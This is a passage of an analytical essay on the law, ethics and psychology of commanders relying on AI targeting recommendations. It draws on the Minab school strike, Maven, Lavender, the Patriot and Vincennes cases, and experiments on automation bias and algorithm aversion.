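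Davidovic thinks banning agents from these tasks is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on nominal human involvement as their main safeguard, test agents together with the people who use them, and build in rules that no language model interprets. Such a rule could require every proposed strike on a person to include one source that the agent had not handled, such as a patrol's original report. Analysts could also review a random hour of the video the agent discarded each day. This would show how often the agent leaves out evidence that amounts to an alibi, but not whether it left any out of tonight's file on the taxi driver.

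## What law and ethics ask of a commander who acts on a mistaken recommendation

Suppose an AI agent leaves the driver's taxi licence out of the file, two analysts initial the page, the commander approves the strike and it kills the driver. The commander has killed a civilian, but that alone doesn't make the strike unlawful. A commander's legal responsibility depends mainly on what they knew, what they could have found out and what they did about it.

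Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but many of its rules still bind them as customary law, which is based on what states do and what they believe the law requires.

### Doubt, verification and proportionality

If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires attackers to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, places of worship and schools.

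Taken literally, the doubt rule would forbid nearly every strike, because some doubt almost always remains. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The Pentagon revised its law of war manual in July 2023 and now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

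A flag that is right 27 percent of the time leaves far too much doubt under any of these readings of the rule. But the rule only helps if someone is aware of the doubt. A commander who sees "validated" on the page may feel no doubt, because the items that would have raised it were left out several steps earlier.

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks this rule is probably customary law too. The rule covers planners as well as commanders, so a planner who approves a target without opening the clips may breach the duty even if the commander, who had good reason to trust the planner, does not.

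Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. A commander does not have to send a patrol into an ambush to confirm that a shape is a truck, but checking the date of a photograph is nearly always feasible. The duty continues after approval, since attackers must call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

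The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. At the brickworks, the estimate was three dead, but families whose houses had been shelled were sleeping in the drying sheds. Because the rule compares expectations, the strike might still count as proportionate even if dozens of them died, provided that three was a reasonable estimate. The estimate was probably unreasonable if everybody knew that shelling had made people homeless and nobody asked where they had gone.

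Proportionality cannot rescue the strike on the taxi driver. The comparison presupposes a genuine military target, and killing him brought no military advantage.

### The reasonable commander

The standard for these judgments is what a competent commander could have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. This "reasonable commander" standard comes partly from the case of General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops burnt much of Finnmark, in northern Norway, and drove out its people in 1944. He wrongly believed that the Soviet army was about to pursue his retreating forces. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction in 1948 because the situation, as it appeared to him, allowed him honestly to conclude that the destruction was necessary.

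That judgment stressed honesty, and later ones added reasonableness. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced officer would weigh civilian harm differently, so it proposed relying on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander." In 2003 the same tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. Its judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected. The lawyers Ian Henderson and Kate Reece call this an objective but qualified standard.

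An honest mistake is therefore not enough. Colonel Moss, who approves everything with a green label, may sincerely believe that the labels are right, but he passes the test only if a competent commander who used the available information could have believed it too. If the trial report that would have satisfied Colonel Hall is lying unread in Moss's inbox, a reasonable commander who had read it might well have approved the strike. Because the test is objective, Moss's decision may then be lawful even though his own reliance on the label was unjustified.

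The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest precedent for relying on a mistaken recommendation. On 7 May 1999, an American bomber hit the embassy and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, believing it housed a Yugoslav arms-supply agency, and the databases of protected sites still listed the embassy at its old address. The prosecutor's committee recommended no investigation. It thought neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

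That seems fair to the aircrew. It also shows that nobody may be at fault under the standard, since each person's reliance may look reasonable on its own. And it is harder to say what a competent officer should know about a language model than about a map. The standard is better read as referring to what a competent commander could defend. A lawyer might argue that clicking "accept" is reasonable because nearly every officer does it, but common practice is only weak evidence that a competent commander could defend it.

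### Levels of certainty

The protocol contains no percentage, but some states have described how certain an attacker must be. American rules of engagement commonly require "positive identification", which they define as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate target. For strikes on terrorism suspects outside active war zones, the Obama administration's 2013 policy required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Later administrations have loosened and tightened that wording. Britain's standard, "substantial doubt", is worded as a level of doubt rather than certainty. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006, in a case on targeted killings, that an army needs well-founded information before it treats a civilian as having lost protection, and that it must verify carefully if in doubt.

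Phrases such as "reasonable certainty" don't specify a probability. One officer may take it to mean 70 percent and another 95, and until recently neither had to say which. When software gives each person a score, someone has to choose the score at which a person is listed as a "probable fighter." Whoever does so is in effect deciding what counts as reasonable certainty for the whole force. That may be an engineer who thinks of it as a setting to tune. A lawyer should see that number, together with the base rate, before the first recommendation goes out.

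### Whether accepting an output counts as verifying it

On one view, the same legal standard applies whatever the source of a commander's information. Commanders have always acted on staff work that they couldn't redo, and a software recommendation is more staff work. Relying on it was lawful if a competent commander who knew the system's record would have done so. Israel has made a related argument. According to Wolf, it maintains that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI.

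People who hold this view can add that verification may sometimes require software. If a model spots children in drone video more often than tired analysts do, an army that has the model but doesn't use it has not done everything feasible to verify its targets.

Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, both international lawyers, are more worried. They think armies have come to treat proportionality as the main test, although the law first requires precautions, and that faster systems will strengthen this tendency. On this side of the dispute, verifying a claim means checking it against other evidence. If the software proposes the taxi driver as a target and the analyst confirms only that it did so, the analyst hasn't verified the claim. This is true however accurate the software is, because its output is still only a claim about this man.

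The word "feasible" settles part of the dispute. In the riverbed, the commander had watched the video, and no patrol or second drone could arrive before the launcher left. Relying on the model's record was compatible with doing everything feasible, because no further check was feasible. If a second drone had been ten minutes away and the launcher had been unable to move, the same reliance would have been a breach, however good the record. So a commander may treat software like a staff product, but staff products have always had to be checked. Israel's defence is sound in principle for the same reason, but it depends on whether people did check as they would have without the software, which the officers who described Lavender deny.

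Judgments of proportionality are harder to delegate to software. It can estimate that a strike will kill three people, but it can't measure whether three deaths are excessive, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Dorsey argues that the comparison requires a commander's judgment in the particular context, and that a habit of working with numbers leads people to overlook harm that isn't counted, such as damage to mental health, displacement or the loss of a water supply. She wants armies to assess the same kinds of harm before and after a strike, so they can learn how accurate their estimates are.

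Her argument doesn't rule out using numbers. American forces have required a more senior officer's approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, which leads to more deliberation. The reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant in Gaza had the opposite effect, because it fixed how many deaths were acceptable before anybody had looked at the particular house. Software estimates can improve a commander's judgment as long as people still discuss the strike when the estimate is low.

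### When the system is faster than its reviewers

In the invented city, the software can produce its 670 flags within minutes. Suppose ten analysts work an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes an hour. They can check 80 people properly, or spend about seven minutes on each of the 670. A headquarters might argue that only seven minutes per person was feasible.

The argument doesn't work for most of the list. The duty to verify applies to each attack, and no rule requires the army to attack everyone the software flags. It could check 80 people today and leave the other 590 alone until it has time to check them. The delay may let some fighters escape. If one of them is about to fire a rocket, the army has a reason to check him first and perhaps to accept a shorter check. But most of the 590 are probably civilians, and the only reason to rush their checks is that the software flagged them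 quickly.

Speed can have military value, for instance if a surprise attack keeps the enemy from firing back. A commander may give speed some weight, because which checks are feasible depends partly on military considerations. The commander is therefore justified in checking a moving launcher less than a building that has stood in the same place for years.

Wolf gives another answer, that armies can take many precautions long before anyone looks at a name. He divides targeting into stages. An army first decides which people or objects are lawful targets. It then chooses a method of sorting them, such as soldiers on the spot, analysts with files, or software, and the features to sort them by. Next it classifies each person, and finally it identifies and locates those it means to attack. Wolf argues that precautions are necessary at every stage, and that some are beyond the control of the person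 at the screen.

The taxi driver could have been saved at several of these stages. If lawyers had defined the target class as people who fight, rather than people who often visit fighters, the software might have used different features. If the designers had included the register of licensed taxis, he might have scored low. A trial on taxi drivers, landlords and brothers would have shown how often the software confused them with fighters. The location can also be wrong. Where's Daddy?, a tool that +972 Magazine described alongside Lavender, reportedly alerted operators when a target reached home. If the target's brother is carrying his phone, a strike can kill the wrong man even when the software has classified the target correctly.

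None of these precautions takes place under fire. A commander with seven minutes to decide may truthfully say that nothing more was possible. But the people who chose the features had a year, and if their choices made proper checks impossible, the commander's lack of time is a poor defence for the force as a whole.

### Justified on the evidence, or wrong but excused

Colonel Pryce, who had the same good grounds as Hall but struck an empty yard and killed two watchmen, would probably pass the legal test. Whether he did something wrong is a separate question, and the answer affects what he and his army owe afterwards.

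Justifying an act means claiming that it was permissible, while excusing it means conceding that it was wrong but denying that the person deserves blame, or full blame. Philosophers also distinguish acts justified on the facts from acts justified on the evidence. Hall's strike was justified in both senses, Pryce's only on the evidence, and Moss's only on the facts.

Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) is mainly about soldiers who fight for an unjust cause they reasonably believe is just. He thinks their mistake can excuse them but does not justify the killing, because their victims have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The same reasoning applies to the watchmen, who didn't know what Pryce's file said about their yard. Nothing in the file could change what Pryce was entitled to do to them.

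In an example of McMahan's, a conscientious driver maintains her car and drives carefully, but a freak failure sends it towards a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to survive, because she chose an activity that she knew could endanger others. Many philosophers find this too harsh on the driver. McMahan's reasoning applies more strongly to a commander in one way, since ordering strikes puts other people at far greater risk than driving does.

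The main argument against McMahan's approach is that nobody can act on facts they don't have. This is a good reason to decide based on the evidence, but it hardly justifies telling the watchmen's families that nothing wrong happened to them.

If Pryce's act was fully justified, the families suffered a misfortune, and anything the army gives them is charity. If it was wrong but excused, he wronged them, and they have a claim to the truth, an apology and compensation. Pryce doesn't deserve punishment, but he has more to answer for than a bystander. He should help find out what went wrong, and he has reason to feel the deaths differently from somebody who only read about them.

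A foreseen death in a justified strike is a different case. Pryce could have claimed a justification, even though the watchmen died, if the rockets had been in the yard and he had known about the watchmen and reasonably judged that stopping the rockets outweighed their lives. But the rockets were not there, so the deaths achieved nothing.

In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), Adil Haque emphasises that a soldier who mistakenly kills a civilian does harm, whereas one who mistakenly spares a fighter fails to prevent it, and that doing harm is generally worse. This makes C large compared with B in the threshold formula, and explains why a commander needs better than even odds that the target is a fighter before killing somebody.

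The distinction between a killing that is right and one that is only excused matters more when software prepares the evidence. If good evidence made a killing fully right, an army could make more of its killings right by withholding inconvenient facts from the commander. An excuse covers only the person who had no means of knowing, so Pryce's excuse doesn't cover a supplier who hid a known fault or a general who forbade rechecking the evidence.

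### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the base.

Sources differ on the death toll in the school strike. Within days, Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 students had died, a figure Reuters could not confirm (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) gave Iranian claims of 168 to 180 dead and quoted a journalist who doubted them because they all came from the regime. In late March, the UN human rights chief cited a reported 168 (OHCHR, *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights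 Volker Türk statement*, 2026). Later counts are lower and closer together. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports 156 dead from Minab's prosecutor, whose breakdown adds up to 155, and 157 from independent investigators, including 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Much of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the targeting data still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not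 connected to the main targeting database.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Work on such lists used to take hours but now took minutes. The officials said some personnel at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

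Both accounts may be right. On present evidence, the school was already wrongly recorded as a base in the data, so Maven did not introduce the mistake. But software can work as designed while its users wrongly believe that it performs a check. The public record does not show whether an algorithm or a person put the site on the first-day list, what confidence the screen showed, if any, or what the commander saw. The evidence does not establish that this was an AI error, though according to the officials AI did play some part.

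Several people could have caught the error. The table sets out the opportunities, with what the Los Angeles Times reports about each.

| Where | What could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence database | Updating the entry when the site changed | The 2019 note never reached it |
| Target preparation | Comparing the file with a recent image | Not public |
| Civilian-harm team | Mapping who used the buildings | Nobody from the team reviewed the site |
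| Maven | A warning that the entry was old | Some users expected one; Palantir added a re-review function afterwards |
| Lawyer and commander | Asking when anyone last confirmed the building's use | Not public |

The Pentagon had expanded its civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it cut their staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The teams' review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake. But a reviewer assigned to find out who used the building would have had a better chance of catching it than someone trying to finish the list.

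The rules on verification are fairly clear here. Article 52 includes schools among its examples. The building had stood there for years and commercially available images showed the playground, so checking it was feasible by almost any definition. A short check against a recent image was possible even under the order for an overwhelming first day. As early as March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) quoted the organization's Washington director as saying that the reported findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Proportionality is barely relevant, because UN investigators found no evidence of military use.

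Those investigators, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council, reported on 17 September. They concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond mere negligence" (quoted in The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*). They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

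The mission also wrote that the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials instead stressed an old database entry. The two accounts could both be true, but intelligence about the commander would have given the staff another reason to look at the building, because someone had to identify which part of the compound he was in.

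Some lawyers who accept that the strike was a disaster reject the finding of a crime, or think it needs more support. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The difficulty seems to be whose knowledge counts. The analyst of 2019 knew that the site had changed, but the commander who ordered the strike may not have. A state can know something through one official and act through another, but criminal guilt generally requires that the same person knew and acted anyway. General awareness that old files contain mistakes might amount to recklessness if the staff deliberately skipped the checks, but only the unreleased Pentagon report could show whether they did.

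Whether anyone could have called off the second missile depends partly on how soon it followed the first. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the second missile came after a brief interval and struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first hit. A photo caption in Fox News puts the interval at about 40 minutes. If both missiles were in flight before the first one hit, nobody could have reconsidered. If the longer interval is correct, there may have been time to look at the site and call off the second strike.

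Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law isn't suited to giving the public quick answers after civilians die. But officials say the Pentagon's investigation has been nearly complete for months, so the law is no longer the main cause of the delay.

### Who answers for unreasonable reliance

A commander who relies unreasonably on a recommendation has breached a duty but often has not committed a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent for the crime of attacking civilians, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that intent was missing. An officer who sincerely but foolishly believes a green label may therefore escape conviction. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient, which is why the word "reckless" matters so much in a finding like the UN mission's. The International Criminal Court has no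 general jurisdiction over the United States or Iran, which are not members. National military law can punish lesser faults. American officers can be charged with dereliction of duty through neglect, and an army can also remove someone from command without a trial.

Superiors may bear more responsibility than the officer who approves the recommendation. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. That doctrine may not cover mistaken reliance on an AI, because a subordinate's honest mistake may not be a crime. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I binds everyone who plans or decides on an attack. A general who orders a thousand strikes in a day, without enough people to check them, has helped decide how much verification each target will get, and had time to think about that decision.

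Developers are the hardest to hold legally responsible. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government retains primary responsibility for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. American courts also give military suppliers broad protection. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, partly because it thought Congress had not wanted such suits over wartime combat.

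Some of this protection is reasonable, since the supplier doesn't choose the targets. It makes less sense if the supplier knows that its customers are misusing the product. If Palantir's staff at Central Command had known that officers expected Maven to catch stale data, they would have been well placed to correct that mistake. There is no public evidence that they knew. A supplier could meet a duty to warn with little effort, and a state could write that duty into its contracts.

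The state is the natural party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to find a guilty individual first. The state also can't excuse itself by saying that its analyst's note was in the wrong system, because both systems belong to it. Only a state can build the framework for responsible reliance that Lewis proposes.

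Lawyers disagree about whether a state has broken the law if everyone involved made a reasonable mistake. If the rules require only reasonable efforts, the state broke no law and owes nothing. States tend to prefer this reading and to pay without admitting liability. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the relatives of Iranians on the airliner, and in 1999 to pay $4.5 million to the families and the injured after the Belgrade bombing. Ethically, the state has the strongest reason to bear the cost when the system fails, because it chose the system and gained from its speed. This holds even though a mistake may excuse the people who made it. Requiring compensation regardless of fault would put the cost on the state and spare families from having to prove what was on a secret screen.

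### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, a group of government experts gave the treaty's review conference a text of "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The experts had agreed on the elements but not on whether they should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Drafts the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons, which does not specify how much a human must know.

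The conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to a Swiss radio and television report cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a General Assembly committee the month before.

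Decision-support systems fall under a separate and much looser UN discussion. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, which affirmed that existing international law applies and asked states for their views. In its April 2025 reply, the Red Cross committee discussed software that supports decisions on the use of force. The resolution does not define how much a person must verify before approving a machine's recommendation, and the Geneva talks won't either. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike in Minab, where the target passed through a chain of people.

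## How predictably people follow machine advice

Some of the staff who prepared the American strikes on Iran reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old data. The fault is mostly theirs if hardly anyone else would have made that mistake, but if most people would have made it, whoever gave them the software should have anticipated it.

Psychologists have studied for decades how people use automated advice, mostly with pilots, doctors and students, and have found that people err in two ways. The same officer may, in one shift, follow machine advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) and reject advice that is accurate enough to follow (algorithm aversion).

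### Why people follow advice they could check

Checking a machine's answer takes effort, and people can avoid that effort by accepting the answer. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues link automation bias to the old idea in psychology that people are "cognitive misers", who simplify hard decisions when they can. People also tend to assume that output is objective and precise because it comes from a computer.

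The resulting mistakes take two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, perhaps despite seeing evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If staff at Central Command skipped checks because they expected Maven to flag stale files, they made an error of omission. Errors of omission are hard to notice because there is no bad recommendation to point to.

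Dobos and colleagues describe another motive, "moral buffering". An officer who orders a strike on her own judgment and kills a family has to live with that choice. If she followed the software's recommendation, she can put some of the blame on the software and on the people who approved its use. This gives her a reason to follow the recommendation even when doing so doesn't protect anyone else.

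But people can follow bad advice without being biased. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that standing procedures might require staff to trust software more than is warranted. An officer who obeys such a procedure acts the same way as one who has stopped thinking, but the cause is a decision made higher up. They suggest in a footnote that Israel's use of Lavender was an example.

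### Why a good record makes mistakes harder to catch

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants whose system was equally reliable throughout missed many more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability.

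Each check that finds nothing probably makes the next one seem less worthwhile. An analyst who has opened 200 files without finding a mistake is likely to skim the next one.

Better software can lead to worse strikes if analysts become less alert to its mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 90 percent are right. Its analysts see mistakes every day, stay alert and catch 70 of the 100 wrong ones, so 30 get through. The supplier then raises the accuracy to 95 percent. The analysts relax and catch only 10 of the 50 mistakes, so 40 get through. At 99 percent, only 10 mistakes could get through even if the analysts caught none. Better software therefore helps in the end, but results may get worse first, and a headquarters will not know that this is happening unless it measures how many mistakes its analysts catch.

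### Why people reject good advice

Seeing a machine fail seems to be the main cause of algorithm aversion. Dobos and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who asked people to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform them.

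Dobos and colleagues suggest that familiarity matters too. People have relied on their eyes all their lives, so they may prefer what they can see to a label from an unfamiliar program, even if they believe the label is probably right.

Fear of blame can also lead people to reject machine advice. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who ignores a sound recommendation and lets a launcher escape may therefore expect less criticism than one who accepts a bad recommendation and hits a bus. The incentive reverses where superiors mainly punish officers for letting launchers escape.

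Dietvorst's participants turned against the model because they saw it make mistakes. Headquarters staff seldom see the system make mistakes, so they seem more likely to develop automation bias than aversion.

### The Patriot shootdowns and USS Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew believed it was heading for their radar and had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet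 as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. By some accounts, the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the crew made the launchers ready. The Tornado case is therefore the better example of people acting on a machine's recommendation.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At that ratio, even a very low false alarm rate would produce more alarms about friendly aircraft than about missiles. Crews who had trained mainly for heavy missile attacks had little reason to expect this. It seems unfair to blame their mistake on individual psychology, since the army had taught them to trust the software and the battery that shot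 down the Tornado lacked its own communications link to headquarters.

Kahn and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The US Navy's inquiry supports the somewhat narrower claim that Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian code, which is not quite the same as labelling it an airliner. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport, and others called out that the plane was descending towards the ship. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time, and its displays gave altitude as a number without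 showing whether it was rising or falling. The inquiry thought that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

Nobody aboard seems to have distrusted Aegis. The crew expected an attack and misread correct data to fit that expectation. The case counts as algorithm aversion only if the term covers any failure to act on a correct output, even by someone who trusts the machine. It still matters for reliance, because a commander who expects to find rockets in a brickworks may misread a page that contains good reasons for doubt.

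### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

Two disasters can't show how often people make these mistakes. Kahn and colleagues set out to measure this in what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny bonus towards a course grade, and 236 finished it. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

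The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They practised on five images with no time limit and learnt after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten images in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The first five of these were easier than the rest.

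After each answer, a supposed team member usually offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In some rounds, participants got no advice and couldn't revise their answer.

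Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds and civilians in 11.6 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust is better calibrated. The cadets reasonably took account of testing, as Colonel Hall did. But in this experiment the description gave them no information about the accuracy of the advice, which the researchers set at random under both descriptions. One sentence about testing nearly doubled the rate at which cadets gave up their own answers, and a supplier could put the same sentence in a brochure.

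The paper's descriptive tables give much higher switching rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, without explaining why they are higher. Leaving out the rounds without advice does not explain the gap, since counting those as rounds without a switch would only lower the 14 percent to about 12. In both groups the lower figure is roughly half the higher one. That would happen if the researchers had counted switches in only half the rounds, such as the easier ones or those with wrong advice, but divided by all of them, though this is a guess. The absolute rates are uncertain by a factor of two, but the comparison between the groups holds either way, because cadets switched about 60 percent as often as civilians on both sets of figures.

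How often people followed wrong advice matters more than how often they switched. Here Kahn and colleagues looked only at advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where a participant could have checked it against the picture. The results depend heavily on which rounds count:

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
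| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong and the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The second row is the more useful of the two published measures because it counts only rounds in which the AI was wrong. But it still includes rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. The third row excludes those rounds. It is an estimate based on the assumptions that the AI was wrong in half the rounds and that people's first answers were right as often as in practice, which was 77 percent of the time for cadets and 52 percent for civilians.

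On a question with two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser, so some of what the experiment counts as bias among the civilians may have been sensible. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice. In their statistical model, they found no link between how often people followed wrong advice and anything else they measured, including knowledge of AI, so the experiment does not show which part of a cadet's background helps.

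Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and also more likely to call it dangerous. The share of civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and concludes that aversion was much more common than bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, and a participant who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. The percentages are based on 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI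 from confidence in one's own answer.

The cadets were student volunteers identifying drawings of aircraft on a survey, with no lives at stake and no general waiting for an answer. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT became widely known in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to defer to an AI may have changed even if the task did not. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

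The participants at West Point also had an earlier answer of their own to defend. Commanders usually don't, so they may follow machine advice more often than the participants did.

### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

A 2024 experiment for the Australian Army produced a quite different result. Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each officer played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon, watching 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which actors played strangers approaching the patrol. The officers clicked a mouse to fire, and their orders allowed them to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent.

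In one set of clips the stranger came out of a cabin in military or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added labels like those of real object-recognition software to some clips, and made some of the labels wrong.

Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. What the stranger was carrying mattered much more. In the sharper version of the cabin clips, the published estimates imply that participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, because most of them shot.

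If so, ignoring the machine was no safeguard, because a correct label on the camera could have saved the stranger if the trainees had paid attention to it. Critics of AI targeting usually worry that people will believe a wrong label, but people can kill a civilian just as easily by ignoring a correct one.

The experiment doesn't rule out that labels influence people, because with 81 participants its margin of error is wide. In the sharper cabin clips, for example, correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by as much as half without the researchers detecting it. The briefing had also warned participants that the labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues note that this may have led some to ignore them. The trainees could also watch the stranger for themselves, whereas the commander at the brickworks had a labelled picture and had not watched the video it came from.

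### Wrong answers from a chatbot

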